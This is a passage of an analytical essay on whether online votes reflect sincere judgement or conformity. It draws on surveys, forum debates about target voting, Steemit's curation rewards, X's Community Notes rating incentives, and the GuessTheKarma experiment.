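Researchers have to infer people's motives from voting records, but some have asked people directly. Priestley and Mesoudi, in *Do Online Voting Patterns Reflect Evolved Features of Human Cognition?* (2015), surveyed 489 Reddit users in November 2013. They drew up a list of 29 reasons for voting after reading four threads in which Reddit users had discussed why they vote. Respondents rated how important each reason was to their own votes, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Priestley and Mesoudi then combined reasons that people tended to rate alike. The table gives some of the results.

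| Reason for voting | Mean importance |
|---|---|
| Wanting other people to see it | 4.27 |
| Whether it is relevant and follows the forum's rules | 3.71 |
| Disagreeing with it | 2.69 |
| How many up or down votes it already has | 1.66 |
| Liking or disliking the person who posted it | 1.60 |

Respondents thought that other people's votes had little influence on them, which counts against the first half of the beauty-contest argument. The 1.66 average covers existing votes as a reason to vote either up or down, so someone who upvotes comments because they are popular and someone who downvotes overrated ones could give the same answers. The low average suggests that neither habit was common, at least as far as people were aware of their motives.

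Younger users and frequent voters gave existing votes more weight. Because frequent voters cast more of the votes, an average over people probably slightly understates how much existing votes influence scores.

The list also covered votes already cast, not votes that people expected. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) comes closer to measuring expectations. It reports a survey of Reddit users about their own opinions, including some they believed their community shared and some they believed it didn't. Users said they would probably upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they believed were shared but only 65.4% of the others.

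Expecting to be in the minority therefore seems to discourage people from voting, even anonymously. This fits the earlier model, in which even a small reward for matching can keep dissenters silent. If 60% of a forum's readers hold one view and 40% hold another, these rates would give the larger side about 66% of the up votes. This would exaggerate the larger side's lead, but a distortion of this size would not often change which side leads.

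### What people may not notice

People often fail to notice that others have influenced them. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), asked 810 Californians why they saved energy. Respondents rated other people's efforts the least important of four reasons, at 2.93 out of 4, compared with 3.41 for protecting the environment. Yet their own reported efforts correlated much more strongly with how often they thought others saved energy (0.45) than with how much they thought saving energy helped the environment (0.06).

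That correlation could arise because people who save energy assume that everybody does. But Nolan and colleagues also ran a field experiment, in which a message about other people's behaviour changed participants' own behaviour more than any other message did. The participants rated this message the least motivating.

In *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) asked 44 Princeton students how susceptible they were to 16 kinds of social influence compared with the average student. On a scale where 4 meant equally susceptible and lower numbers meant less susceptible, their mean answer was 3.69, a small but statistically significant difference. Pronin and colleagues attribute it partly to people looking for signs of conformity in their own thoughts while judging others by what they do. The same bias should make forum users overestimate how much others follow the crowd,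 so their suspicions about other voters are also weak evidence.

Priestley and Mesoudi suspected that their respondents were unaware of how much votes affected them, because a planted up vote had made the next up vote 32% more likely in Muchnik's experiment. But the two results may be compatible. A 32% increase means that about one in four of the resulting up votes wouldn't have happened otherwise, so a voter could honestly say that scores usually make no difference.

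People should also be better at reporting some motives than others. An entrant in Keynes's contest who passes over a favourite face to pick a more popular one knows they are doing so, but a reader who likes a comment more because it has 40 points may not notice the score's influence. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence against calculated beauty-contest voting, unless people were embarrassed to admit to it, and weaker evidence against voters being influenced by the crowd without noticing.

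Other research is mixed on how far to trust such answers. *The Language of Approval* (2025) estimates which features of wording lead to positive feedback on Reddit, and the results broadly agree with what users have said they value. But browsing records in *Consumers and Curators* (2017) show that only about 17% of participants regularly opened a Reddit post or its comments before voting on it. Many of the others must often have based their votes on the headline, or perhaps the score. This is less of a problem for comments, since readers can see the text without opening anything.

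Priestley and Mesoudi recruited their respondents through three Reddit forums, one of them about how Reddit works, and advised scepticism until someone repeats the study with a broader sample.

### Should a vote depend on the current score?

LessWrong users have long disagreed about whether to vote a comment towards a particular score. One respondent to an early questionnaire, *essayquestion poll voting*, said they sometimes voted down a comment they thought was overrated, even if they would have voted it up had its score been 0. Another called this practice "extremely harmful".

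Rafael Harth reopened the question in *do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*. Harth had cast a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one, on a post that Harth would have upvoted if its score had been lower. The alternative is to vote on merit and ignore the total, which one participant called blind voting.

Blind voting is simple, keeps each vote independent of earlier ones, and matches the site's guidance that an up vote means "I want to see more of this". One opponent of target voting argued that a crowd can't be wise if too many of its members are thinking about what the others think. The same user called target voting "spitevoting", because people end up voting against comments they like and for comments they dislike.

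A user called jimmy replied that blind votes are almost no guide to how much people like something. A post that every reader thinks barely deserves an upvote would get an enormous score, while one that half of readers find extremely important would not stand out. If people vote toward a target score, the score should settle near the median target, as in the earlier example.

But the median can also bury a comment that a minority loves. Suppose 100 people read each of two comments, in random order, and each person has one ordinary vote.

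| Comment | Blind voting | Target voting, indifferent readers abstain | Target voting, indifferent readers aim for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 think it slightly good and worth 5 points | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 think it superb and worth 100 points, 50 are indifferent | 50 | 50 | About 6 on average |

Target voting puts the superb comment well ahead only if indifferent readers don't vote on it. Harth abstained in such cases, reasoning that getting nothing from a post is a poor reason to be confident that it deserves a low score. That seems the right policy, but it takes some restraint, and a site can't easily check whether people follow it.

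A member of the LessWrong team, speaking personally, defended target voting because votes decide how long a post stays on the front page and whether the site collapses a comment. In their view, readers who want more comments like a given one may still reasonably decide that it has enough points. They added that blind voting could give mildly good comments 80 points and mildly bad ones −80, which would make the site feel very punishing. An opponent doubted this, arguing that readers have different standards and most use downvotes sparingly, so only a terrible comment would reach −80.

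Choosing the target is also difficult. A voter can base it on what they got from the comment or on what the average reader would get from it. The second requires predicting other people's opinions, and one participant pointed out that LessWrong users had recently done badly at guessing what other users believed. This is the closest the debate comes to Keynes's contest, although the voter still gains nothing by guessing correctly.

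When some people vote without regard to the current score and others vote to move it towards a target, the final score depends on who votes first. *karma votes blind to or accounting for score* gives the example of a bad article with one interesting idea. Twenty readers want to vote it down, five like it, and twenty think it should have exactly 0 points. If the five vote first, the readers who want 0 bring the score back to 0, and the twenty critics then take it to −20. If the critics vote first, the readers who want 0 raise the score from −20 to 0, and the five then take it to 5.

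Most participants seem to have mixed the two approaches. At one point only Harth had chosen the poll option for voting primarily on the total, but an opponent conceded that most people seemed to prefer giving the total some weight.

### A down vote from someone who likes the comment

Suppose a comment has 30 points, all from blind voters who like it. Another reader likes it too but thinks it deserves 15, and votes it down. The score falls to 29, and anyone who takes votes as opinions will conclude that one reader disliked the comment.

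If 14 more readers do the same, the comment reaches 15 points, with 30 up votes and 15 down votes. A third of its voters appear to dislike it, although all 45 like it. The score is partly a count of people who like the comment and partly a judgement about how many points it should have. If the 15 target voters had come first, they would have voted it up to 15, and the other 30 would have taken it to 45.

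How much this matters depends on how the site sorts comments. If it sorts by score, the down votes have the effect the target voters intended. If it sorts by the proportion of up votes, as Reddit's default order roughly did, the comment, at 67%, drops below one with ten up votes and two down votes, at 83%, which the target voters may not have intended.

### Habits on the EA Forum

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In an April 2026 post in *Clara Torres Latorre's Quick takes* (2025), a running series of short posts, Torres Latorre admitted to voting differently depending on the current vote count and called it "standard herding bias". Several users replied by describing their own voting habits.

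| User | Reported habit | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Torres Latorre | Tends to vote in the direction the score already points | Herding, probably an information cascade |
| Toby Tremlett, a moderator | Asks whether a comment is overrated, underrated or correctly rated | Target voting |
| Dylan Richardson | Neglects to upvote posts with very low scores, for fear of promoting a flawed one | Silence, from either a cascade or discomfort at standing apart |
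| Linch | Avoids voting down anything already below zero, unless it is very bad | Target voting, but only below zero |
| Tandena Wagner | Votes up low scores, votes down high ones, and goes more by merit in between | Mostly target voting |

Torres Latorre described the reflex as thinking that a post must be valuable because it has positive karma. Someone who thinks this way is using votes as evidence, which fits a cascade better than a wish to match the crowd. Tremlett saw no problem with considering the total when voting. For example, Tremlett thought Torres Latorre's own remark didn't deserve a negative score, but might have voted it down at over 60 points.

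Richardson's habit is harder to classify. If a low score makes Richardson think the post probably has a flaw, this is a cascade. If the embarrassment comes from being one of the few people to approve, avoiding it is a small private reward for matching other voters, which the beauty-contest argument requires. Either way, Richardson withholds a vote instead of casting an insincere one. Nobody in the exchange described predicting where a score would end up and voting to match it.

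LessWrong and the EA Forum are small, overlapping communities, and the people who join discussions about voting are probably those who think about it most. Their accounts are good evidence that these habits exist, but don't show how common the habits are on Reddit or Amazon.

### Writing for expected votes

Commenters have a clearer reason than voters to predict how others will vote, because commenters receive the points. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) reports a small survey of Stack Overflow users in which half said they aimed to raise their reputation score, which depends largely on other people's votes. Only 12.9% of those who voted said they did so to earn badges, and the voting badges reward people for casting votes, regardless of how others vote.

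Will Newsome's *Rationality tip* advised LessWrong users to predict the karma of every comment they wrote, as Newsome had done for several months. The habit forced Newsome to think about what readers believed, how they would react and how cascades might develop. Comments written with this in mind earned significantly more karma. When Newsome expected a comment to score −3 and it fell to −6, it often returned to −3 within a few hours, as it would if target voters were moving it toward the score they thought it deserved.

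Newsome saw a danger here too, describing karma as "reinforcement learning for meshing with local preconceptions". One reader replied that most down votes punished style and rhetoric, not unpopular beliefs. Another thought that expecting a comment to be voted down was nearly a reason not to post it. Newsome later revealed a prediction that the post would get 8 points. One reader was tempted to vote it down to make the prediction come true, but voted it up as originally intended.

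Commenters can create a beauty contest even if every reader votes sincerely. Suppose 70 of a forum's 100 readers hold view A and 30 hold view B, and everyone votes up comments they agree with and votes down the rest. A comment for A will score 40 and a comment for B will score −40. A commenter who believes B but wants karma should argue for A or say nothing. If all commenters think this way, nobody will argue for B, even though the ranking will accurately reflect what readers think of the posted comments.

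This resembles the game about sharing posts for likes more than Keynes's newspaper contest, because authors mainly have to predict readers rather than one another. They also have to consider other authors if readers tire of repetition. Suppose that nobody votes down and each reader votes up only one comment, chosen at random from those they agree with. If ten authors argue for A, they average 7 points each, and one who switches to B gets 30. The incentive to switch disappears when seven argue for A and three for B, since they all then average 10. Competition for votes can therefore protect minority views, but down votes weaken this protection, because a lone comment for B may get as many as 70 down votes.

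Readers may also vote down authors who are too obviously writing for votes. One of the 29 reasons in Priestley and Mesoudi's survey was voting something down because its author "expects upvotes". People tended to rate this reason much as they rated voting down unoriginal material.

Votes can shape what gets written even when no author plans for them. In the Stack Overflow experiment with planted votes, Wachs and colleagues found that one anonymous up vote made people 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. A second vote had no further effect, which suggests people cared more about being noticed than about maximising their points. If popular authors stay and ignored ones leave, a forum's comments will move towards its readers' tastes even if everyone who stays writes what they think.

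## Platforms that reward voters for agreeing with the outcome

Ordinary forums don't reward voters for agreeing with the outcome, and few voters report looking for such a reward. Two other platforms have rules that do reward agreement. Steemit pays people in cryptocurrency for voting early on posts that later become popular. X, formerly Twitter, gives people more say over the fact-checking notes on its posts if their ratings match the final verdict. Beauty-contest voting should be most likely on platforms like these.

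### Early votes on Steemit

Steemit looks much like Reddit, but its votes determine who gets paid. The platform creates new tokens of its own currency and shares them between people who write popular posts and people who vote for them. Voting costs nothing because the money comes from a common pool. A vote counts for more if the voter holds more Steem Power, a long-term stake in the currency. Users call the largest holders whales and the smallest minnows.

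*Curation Rewards and Voting Incentive* explains the payments using the votes of Larimer, who was a whale, or a user with a large stake in the platform. One upvote from him earned the post's author about $150 and paid Larimer $50, though another passage gives his payment as $25. Early voters also received a share of the money from later votes. If the post eventually earned $10,000, Larimer's $25 would grow to about $1,500.

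How much voters earned depended on when they voted. Anyone who voted in a post's first 30 minutes gave up part of the reward, and the first whale to vote generally received 80% of what all the voters earned.

| When Larimer votes on the $10,000 post | Reward |
|---|---|
| After 15 minutes, before any other whale | $750 |
| After 30 minutes, before any other whale | $1,500 |
| Seconds after another whale | $200 at best |

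Suppose Larimer finds this post after 15 minutes. Voting at once earns $750. Waiting another 15 minutes earns $1,500 if no other whale votes first and about $200 if one does, so waiting earns more on average only if the chance of another whale voting first is below 58%. Other whales face the same choice, so each has a reason to vote a little sooner than the rest.

The simplest strategy Larimer described was to record how long whales usually took to vote for each author, and vote before them. A cleverer bot could look for minnows whose early votes tended to go to posts that later succeeded, and copy them. Neither strategy requires an opinion of the post. Most bots already relied on such guesswork. One user who replied had spent two weeks trying to earn money by reading posts and voting by hand, and had done well until some of the bots began voting earlier.

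A Steemit voter resembles Keynes's investor more than an entrant in the newspaper contest. Investors profit by buying a share before other people want it. Similarly, Steemit voters gain when later voters agree with them, but they lose to those who voted earlier. A high score makes it easy to match the crowd on a forum, but on Steemit it discourages further voting. Larimer saw little financial sense in voting for a post that other whales had already backed, unless many more were likely to follow.

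People apparently still voted for posts that were already trending. In another reply, a user wondered why so many did this and attributed it to "the sheep effect", though the exposure effect seems at least as likely. Whatever the cause, those voters weren't choosing the posts that would earn them the most money.

Most users had little financial reason to vote with the crowd. Larimer thought that minnows, the users with small stakes, were unlikely to earn any significant return on their votes. In the earlier notation, b was close to zero for most accounts and very large for a few, but the votes of those few largely determined the ranking.

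### Would good posts win anyway?

Larimer expected quality to survive for two reasons. First, ordinary users' votes had influence, and a bot would have to predict quality to predict those votes. He expected programmers to start checking posts for signs of quality, such as images, links, headings and length. Second, if bots filled the site with bad posts, the Steem Power they earned would become worthless, so whales would have to maintain some minimum standard.

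Owning the currency only weakly deters voters from harming its value, because all holders share the loss. Suppose a whale with 2% of all Steem Power can earn $1,500 by backing a bad but predictable post. If that vote lowers the total value of everyone's holdings by $10,000, the whale loses only $200 and still comes out $1,300 ahead. Larimer similarly argued that no selfish whale would cast a down vote, because the voter bears the cost while everyone else shares the benefit.

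The argument about sincere voters is better, since a bot has to forecast people's tastes if enough of the later votes depend on those tastes. But the argument holds only if sincere votes also produce a good ranking. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) examines this with a mathematical model of the site. Each user likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1, and the ideal order ranks posts by how much all users like them in total. Honest users vote for their favourites among the posts near the top of the list, with a strength that matches how much they like them.

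Each vote also uses up some of the voter's voting power. On Steemit, the power used by a full-strength vote takes about 2.4 hours to recover, and a post collects votes for seven days, so a user can cast about 70 full-strength votes in that time. Kiayias and colleagues proved that honest voting always produces the ideal order if everyone holds the same amount of Steem Power and the list has no more than 70 posts. If the list is longer or holdings differ, honest voting can put the wrong post even in first place.

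A simplified version of the proof shows how unequal holdings of Steem Power can change the ranking. One voter with 10 units likes post A fully (1) and post B somewhat (0.45). Another with 1 unit likes only B (1). Their combined liking is 1 for A and 1.45 for B, so B should come first. But weighting by Steem Power puts A first, with a score of 10 to B's 5.5.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the ideal order counts people equally and a site that weights votes by money was bound to depart from it sometimes. The proof doesn't show how often. The limit on voting power may be a bigger problem in practice. In a simulation with 300 honest users who had equal holdings, only the top three of 100 posts ended up in the right order.

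Kiayias and colleagues also added selfish users, who voted only for one post that everyone disliked. With 100 honest users, that post gained nothing until there were about 50 selfish ones, and then quickly overtook everything else. But a single selfish user was enough to ruin the order by their main measure, which counts how many posts are in the right order, starting from the top. That measure is very strict, because swapping the first two posts reduces it to 1 even if the rest of the list is perfect. The selfish users behave like an author with fake accounts, not like bots trying to pick winners. Voters in the model earn nothing for voting, so it can't show whether such bots would have learned to look for quality.

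*Can Social News Websites Pay for Content and Curation?* (Thelwall, 2017) reports what posts had earned by July 2017. Of 58,054 first posts by new members, 82% earned nothing, while the top post made $20,681. Of 925,092 later posts, 78% earned nothing and the top post made $44,529. With rewards this uneven, a whale had a lot to gain from guessing which few posts would succeed.

The successful first posts tended to be friendly introductions. The word "name" appeared in 35% of first posts that earned at least 10 cents but only 18% of the rest. Posts about news, diet advice and currency trading tended to do badly. Personal posts also did better later on. Thelwall concluded that making connections had driven the site more than providing useful content. Larimer had expected bots to look for signs of quality such as length, but length had almost no relationship with what first posts earned after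 August 2016, and only a low to moderate one for later posts.

This doesn't support Larimer's optimism or show that bots were to blame. Members may have sincerely enjoyed welcoming newcomers. They may also have hoped for votes in return, since two people who vote for each other both make money. Trading votes is insincere, but it isn't a beauty contest, because neither person has to care what the crowd thinks.

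Steemit's later history is a poor test of whether careless voting destroys its currency's value, because the currency's fortunes depended partly on a fight over ownership. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Crypto Logic*, the investor Justin Sun bought Steemit in December 2019, along with a fifth of the tokens in circulation. When users pushed for a rule change to limit his power, Sun persuaded several cryptocurrency exchanges to vote with their own millions of tokens and won control of the rules. Many long-standing users then left for a rival system called Hive. The Institute judges that platforms of this type have lacked good content, but their struggle to attract users could be enough to explain that.

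### How Community Notes rewards a match

X has a programme, launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, that lets volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses these ratings to select which notes everyone will see. Rating a note is much like voting on a comment, although notes aren't ranked comments.

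In September 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact score of zero and could write notes only after raising it to five. According to Social Media Today, the score goes up when a contributor rates a note before it has a final status and the rating later matches that status. It goes down when the rating is the opposite of the final status. Notes that never reach a status of Helpful or Not Helpful don't affect it.

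Say that a match adds one point and a mismatch takes one away. A contributor thinks a note is unhelpful but believes that, if it gets a verdict, there is an 80% chance of the verdict being Helpful. Calling it helpful gains 0.6 points on average, and calling it unhelpful loses 0.6. If b is now the value of a point, this contributor will rate against their own view when

2b(2p − 1) > v.

The new factor of 2 arises because the platform punishes voters for voting against the outcome as well as rewarding them for voting with it, which makes conforming twice as attractive as it would be with the reward alone.

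The contributor can also skip the note, which leaves the score unchanged. For someone who expects to be outvoted, skipping is safer than rating honestly and less unpleasant than pretending to agree. So the rule may lead dissenters to abstain more often than to rate against their own views.

Matching also affects whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes an algorithm that works in two rounds. After the first, it calculates how often each person's ratings matched the notes' final statuses, with a heavy deduction for rating an abusive note helpful. It excludes anyone who scores below 0.66 from the second round, so a person who rated 20 notes must match on at least 14, even without a deduction.

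This score uses only ratings made within 48 hours of a note's creation, because X publishes the ratings after that. It also excludes ratings made once the note's status was known. To earn credit, raters therefore have to predict the final verdict, which makes Community Notes closer to Keynes's contest than an ordinary forum is. If a forum rewarded voters for matching the score shown beside a comment, they could just copy it.

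The reward is still modest. The pressure to agree with the outcome should be strongest on new contributors who want to write notes, because someone who never wants to write one has no use for five points, and someone who already has fifty can have some mismatches without much consequence.

### A target that isn't a simple majority

X shows a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. To judge this, the algorithm looks for patterns in who tends to agree with whom. It treats each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as the sum of four parts:

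rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Positions are numbers on a single scale, which the algorithm works out from the ratings. The last part is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. It accounts for the support a note gets from its own side, and what remains is the note's helpfulness. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.4 and labels it Not Helpful if its helpfulness is below −0.05.

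Imagine 100 raters, of whom 70 are at −1 and 30 at +1. The overall average is 0.2 and nobody is unusually generous.

| Note | Larger camp says helpful | Smaller camp says helpful | Average rating | Estimated helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Hidden |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.50 | Shown |
| A, if half the smaller camp conforms | 100% | 50% | 0.85 | 0.55 | Shown |

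Notes A and B have the same average rating, but only B has support from both camps. A stays hidden but isn't labelled Not Helpful, so nobody gains or loses points on it. Because members of the larger camp can't raise their scores just by agreeing with one another, they have to consider whether the other side would accept the note too.

A partisan who tries to answer that question could give a more useful rating than one who sincerely approves of everything from their own side. The rule also doesn't simply pull the smaller camp towards the larger one, since members of both have to think about the other.

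The last row shows what happens if half of the smaller camp expects A to pass and rates it helpful for that reason. The algorithm finds support from both sides and shows the note, which would not have passed on honest ratings. An algorithm that looks for agreement between opponents depends on them to report their disagreements honestly, so insincere ratings may distort its results more than they would distort a simple count.

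### Ratings before and after September 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after the rule began. X publishes the ratings but not the raters' positions, so they reconstructed the positions week by week with X's published code. The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained there moved closer to the centre, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41.

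Newcomers didn't cause the fall, since about half of the people who joined between October and January were on the smaller side, compared with less than a third of earlier raters. Over those months, the share of earlier raters on the smaller side fell from 31.4% to 24.8%, while the share among newcomers barely changed. With a later version of the code, the fall among earlier raters was smaller, from 30.8% to 27.8%.

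Alimohammadi and colleagues take this as a sign that people who lived through the rule change became more strategic. The timing makes that doubtful. The September announcement set the five-point requirement for new contributors, and according to Techyes (2022), Twitter didn't extend it to everyone until December. So in the autumn, newcomers had more to gain from matching than earlier raters did, yet the earlier raters were the ones whose ratings shifted. Newcomers may have conformed from their first rating and would otherwise have been even further from the larger camp, but a comparison that begins with their first ratings can't show this.

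Raters may also have gained something by matching the outcome before September. The Community Notes page on helpfulness scores has separate rules for notes written before and after 18 May 2022, which suggests that the platform was already using matches to decide whose ratings counted. If so, the study compares a weaker reward with a stronger one.

The second piece of evidence comes from 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after 1 October. Before that date, the product of a rater's position and a note's position predicted the rating well, with a rank correlation of 0.792. From then to the end of the year, the correlation was 0.525. These people were voting less along camp lines, as they would if they had started to aim for a shared verdict.

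The correlation that Alimohammadi and colleagues reported would also fall if people had started rating different notes. Suppose a man rates notes about elections along party lines and notes about fake shark photographs on their merits. If elections make up three-quarters of his ratings in summer and half in autumn, the correlation will fall, although he would still rate any given note the same way. A similar shift happened across the platform, where notes on controversial topics fell from 76% of all ratings to 54% by one of the classifications the paper used. The correlation doesn't separate a change in how people rate from a change in what they rate.

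### Fewer ratings on controversial notes

The most persuasive finding covers 1,052 raters who were active before the change. Between the 12 weeks before 1 October and the 12 weeks after, those in the smaller camp reduced the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points more than the others did. They didn't rate fewer notes overall, and may have rated slightly more, so they seem to have switched to safer notes rather than lost interest. The points system encourages this because the outcome of a controversial note is hard to predict and such notes often never reach a status, while an easy note almost guarantees a point.

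Comparing the two camps over the same weeks removes the effects of anything that influenced both equally, which includes much of what else was happening at the time. Twitter was adding contributors in larger groups and showing notes to more of the public. The platform also helps choose which notes people rate, and Community Notes lists several of the criteria it uses, including how many likes a post will probably receive.

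It doesn't rule out an effect from the change of owner. Elon Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022, in the middle of the later period. The researchers describe the positions as ideology, which suggests that the camps are roughly political. If so, the takeover could easily have affected them differently. One side may have become keener to argue over politics and the other less keen, without either thinking about their Rating Impact. Weekly figures for the four weeks between the rule and the takeover would help to separate their effects, though four weeks is a short time to detect a shift of this size.

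The finding is also statistically fragile (p = 0.028), and it depends on which topics count as controversial. The researchers' list includes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but leaves out climate change. They used three methods to sort notes into topics, and these agreed on only 11% of the notes that all three could classify. The two methods that used language models agreed with each other about 75% of the time. Reassuringly, the overall move away from controversial notes appeared with all three methods.

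Alimohammadi and colleagues found a similar divide in the notes that X displayed. The share of posts whose first note reached Helpful status rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% on others. But X loosened its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which is presumably why both figures rose. A looser definition mainly helps notes that had narrowly missed the old one, and notes that divide the camps tend to miss by a wide margin. The change could therefore have widened the gap between topics even if nobody rated differently.

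When the researchers instead counted a note as controversial if it had an extreme position on the scale, the share for controversial notes fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, which a looser definition can't explain. However, the 95% interval for the 14.3% figure runs from about 7% to 33%, so the share may not have fallen.

One result seems to be evidence against conformity. After the change, the algorithm's average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76%. If more people were aiming at the same verdict, their ratings should generally have become easier to predict. Conformity could make ratings harder to predict if people's guesses about the verdict were very noisy. For someone who weighs their own opinion and their guess equally, the random error in the guess would need to have more than three times the variance of the random error in the opinion. A sudden increase in unfamiliar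 raters and topics seems a simpler explanation for the rise in error.

The data fit the idea that the reward made some raters more cautious, particularly about controversial notes. But the platform also changed its rules, contributors, definition of success and owner within a few months, which could explain the data about as well. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison of controversial and other notes descriptive and say that it doesn't identify the cause.

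### What conformity would do to the verdicts

Whether or not raters conformed in 2022, one can work out what would happen if they did. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that raters balance their own opinion against the verdict they expect, as in Morris and Shin's game. The best rating is then

report = (1 − w) × own signal + w × anticipated consensus.

If w is 0, the algorithm's estimate of each note's helpfulness approaches the true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If w is above 0, the estimates generally settle on wrong values for at least some notes, and more ratings don't correct them.

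Note B from the earlier table shows how this happens. Its sincere ratings average 0.7, which gives the note a helpfulness of 0.5. Suppose that notes on its topic usually fail, so everyone expects a verdict worth only 0.4. At w = 0.5, the average rating falls to 0.55 and the estimated helpfulness to 0.35, so X hides a note that both camps like. Adding a thousand raters with the same low expectation wouldn't change the result.

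If everyone had expected 0.7 instead, the average would have stayed at 0.7. The damage comes from mistakes that raters share, such as believing that a certain author or topic never succeeds.

The model also predicts that the smaller camp will look smaller than it is. Each rater's estimated position is a weighted average of their true position and a common one that leans towards the larger camp. If the true position gets 60% of the weight and the common one is 0.3 on the larger camp's side, a rater whose true position is 0.1 on the smaller camp's side will appear to be 0.06 on the larger camp's side. This would produce the kind of fall the researchers observed, from 41.6% to 36.2%. But they assumed a positive w rather than estimating it from the ratings, and a real change in opinions would look the same.

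They also assume that w is higher for controversial notes, because raters plausibly feel more pressure to anticipate the verdict there. But under the points system, guessing earns almost nothing when a verdict could go either way, because p is close to one half, so a rater may as well be honest or skip the note.

Members of the smaller camp seem to have skipped notes, which would do a different kind of damage. A note needs support from both camps to appear, so if one camp stops rating controversial notes, good notes on those subjects won't appear, even if every rating given is sincere. The model leaves this out because it treats ratings as missing at random.

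## How well vote rankings match independent judgements

Researchers can check a ranking without knowing why people voted as they did. They ask people who haven't seen the scores to judge the same items, then compare those judgements with the ranking. But they first have to decide what makes one item better than another.

Jokes and photographs are naturally judged by majority taste, medical advice by expert opinion, and answers to questions like how many dots a picture contains by the known right answer. These standards can give different results. For example, 80% of readers might like a friendly but mistaken explanation of a tax rule that an accountant would mark low. Ranking that explanation first would accurately reflect readers' judgement but misinform them.

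The beauty-contest argument is about whether rankings reflect what readers think, so the fairest test is to compare them with majority taste. *The Language of Approval* similarly treats a Reddit score as a sign of the community's approval, not a guarantee of accuracy. Experts don't always provide a firm standard either. In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, dermatologists reviewed 300 Reddit posts from people asking about their skin and agreed on the diagnosis only 52.3% of the time, perhaps because the photographs were poor.

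Majority taste can be defined in more than one way. A comment with 50 up votes and 30 down votes has the same net score as one with 20 up votes and none down. More people liked the first, but a larger share of voters liked the second. Most researchers avoid this problem by asking which of two items more people prefer, or how many votes each would get if the same number of people saw both.

### A game that collected second opinions

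*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) compared Reddit scores with the preferences of people who couldn't see the scores. Players of an online game were shown two images from the same Reddit community, along with their original titles. Before seeing the scores, they chose the image they preferred and guessed which one had received more votes on Reddit. The 2,660 people who played in early 2017 made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs from eight communities, or about 50 per pair.

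| What the researchers compared | How often the two matched |
|---|---|
| Higher Reddit score and the majority's preference | 68.0% |
| The same, for a top-5% image against one from the bottom half | Almost 90% |
| More views on Imgur, which hosted many of the images, and the majority's preference | 64.7% |
| One player's own preference and the higher Reddit score | 54.0% |
| One player's guess and the higher Reddit score | 60.6% |

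A coin toss would match 50% of the time, so 68% is a rather poor result for Reddit. But some of the mismatches are probably due to sampling error in the players' judgements. If 55% of all possible players would prefer one image, a sample of 50 players will still put the other image ahead about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect ranking would therefore fall well short of 100% on close pairs.

Many pairs seem to have been close. Individual players agreed with Reddit much less often than the majority did, as we would expect if most majorities were small. The two agreement rates are consistent with the preferred image winning by about 61% to 39% on average, assuming that majorities were equally large whether Reddit was right or wrong. When Reddit ranked a pair wrongly, it typically put an image preferred by about 40% of people above one preferred by about 60%.

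Reddit's rankings matched players' judgements about 60% of the time where players were most divided and about 75% where they largely agreed, so Reddit still ranked about a quarter of the clearer cases wrongly. It also did worse in larger communities, which Glenski and colleagues suggest is because posts there face more competition for attention. However, eight communities are too few to establish a trend.

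Most pairs were of images with fairly similar scores, which makes the overall result look worse than it would for images chosen at random. But every pair included at least one image from the top quarter, because test players had complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard. When an image had been posted more than once under the same title, the researchers used its highest score. This makes Reddit look better, because an image that failed once and succeeded later counts only as a success.

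Many players came from a Reddit community about online games, so their tastes may differ from those of the people who voted. They also saw some of the images years after the original vote. The percentages could easily be different for comments, because people can judge a photograph in a second or two, whereas a long comment may need careful reading and some knowledge of the subject. However, comments on a busy page face the same competition for attention.

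### How well can a voter guess the crowd's verdict?

Voters in a beauty contest have to predict other people's votes, and the game measured how well people do this without seeing a score. Players' guesses matched Reddit's result 6.6 percentage points more often than their own preferences did, so they knew something about other people's tastes, but about two in five guesses were wrong.

Errors on this scale make voting against one's own opinion much less attractive. If p is 0.606, the earlier condition, b(2p − 1) > v, requires matching the crowd to be worth almost five times as much as voting sincerely. A forum voter's task may be easier than the game, because most votes on many sites are up votes, so it is fairly safe to guess that a comment will end up above zero. But guessing which comments will do best, as a Steemit voter must, is closer to the players' task.

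The 174 players who reported heavy use of Reddit on every question were no better than the rest at guessing Reddit's winner, and people who followed a particular community did about as well on its images as people who didn't use Reddit at all. Part of the reason must be that the results were partly luck. Even someone who knew the majority's preference in every pair would have named Reddit's winner only 68% of the time. The result depends on who happens to be reading in the first hour, so a voter can't reliably predict it.

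### Eight copies of the same market

Each Reddit post has only one history, so it is hard to know how much of its score was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

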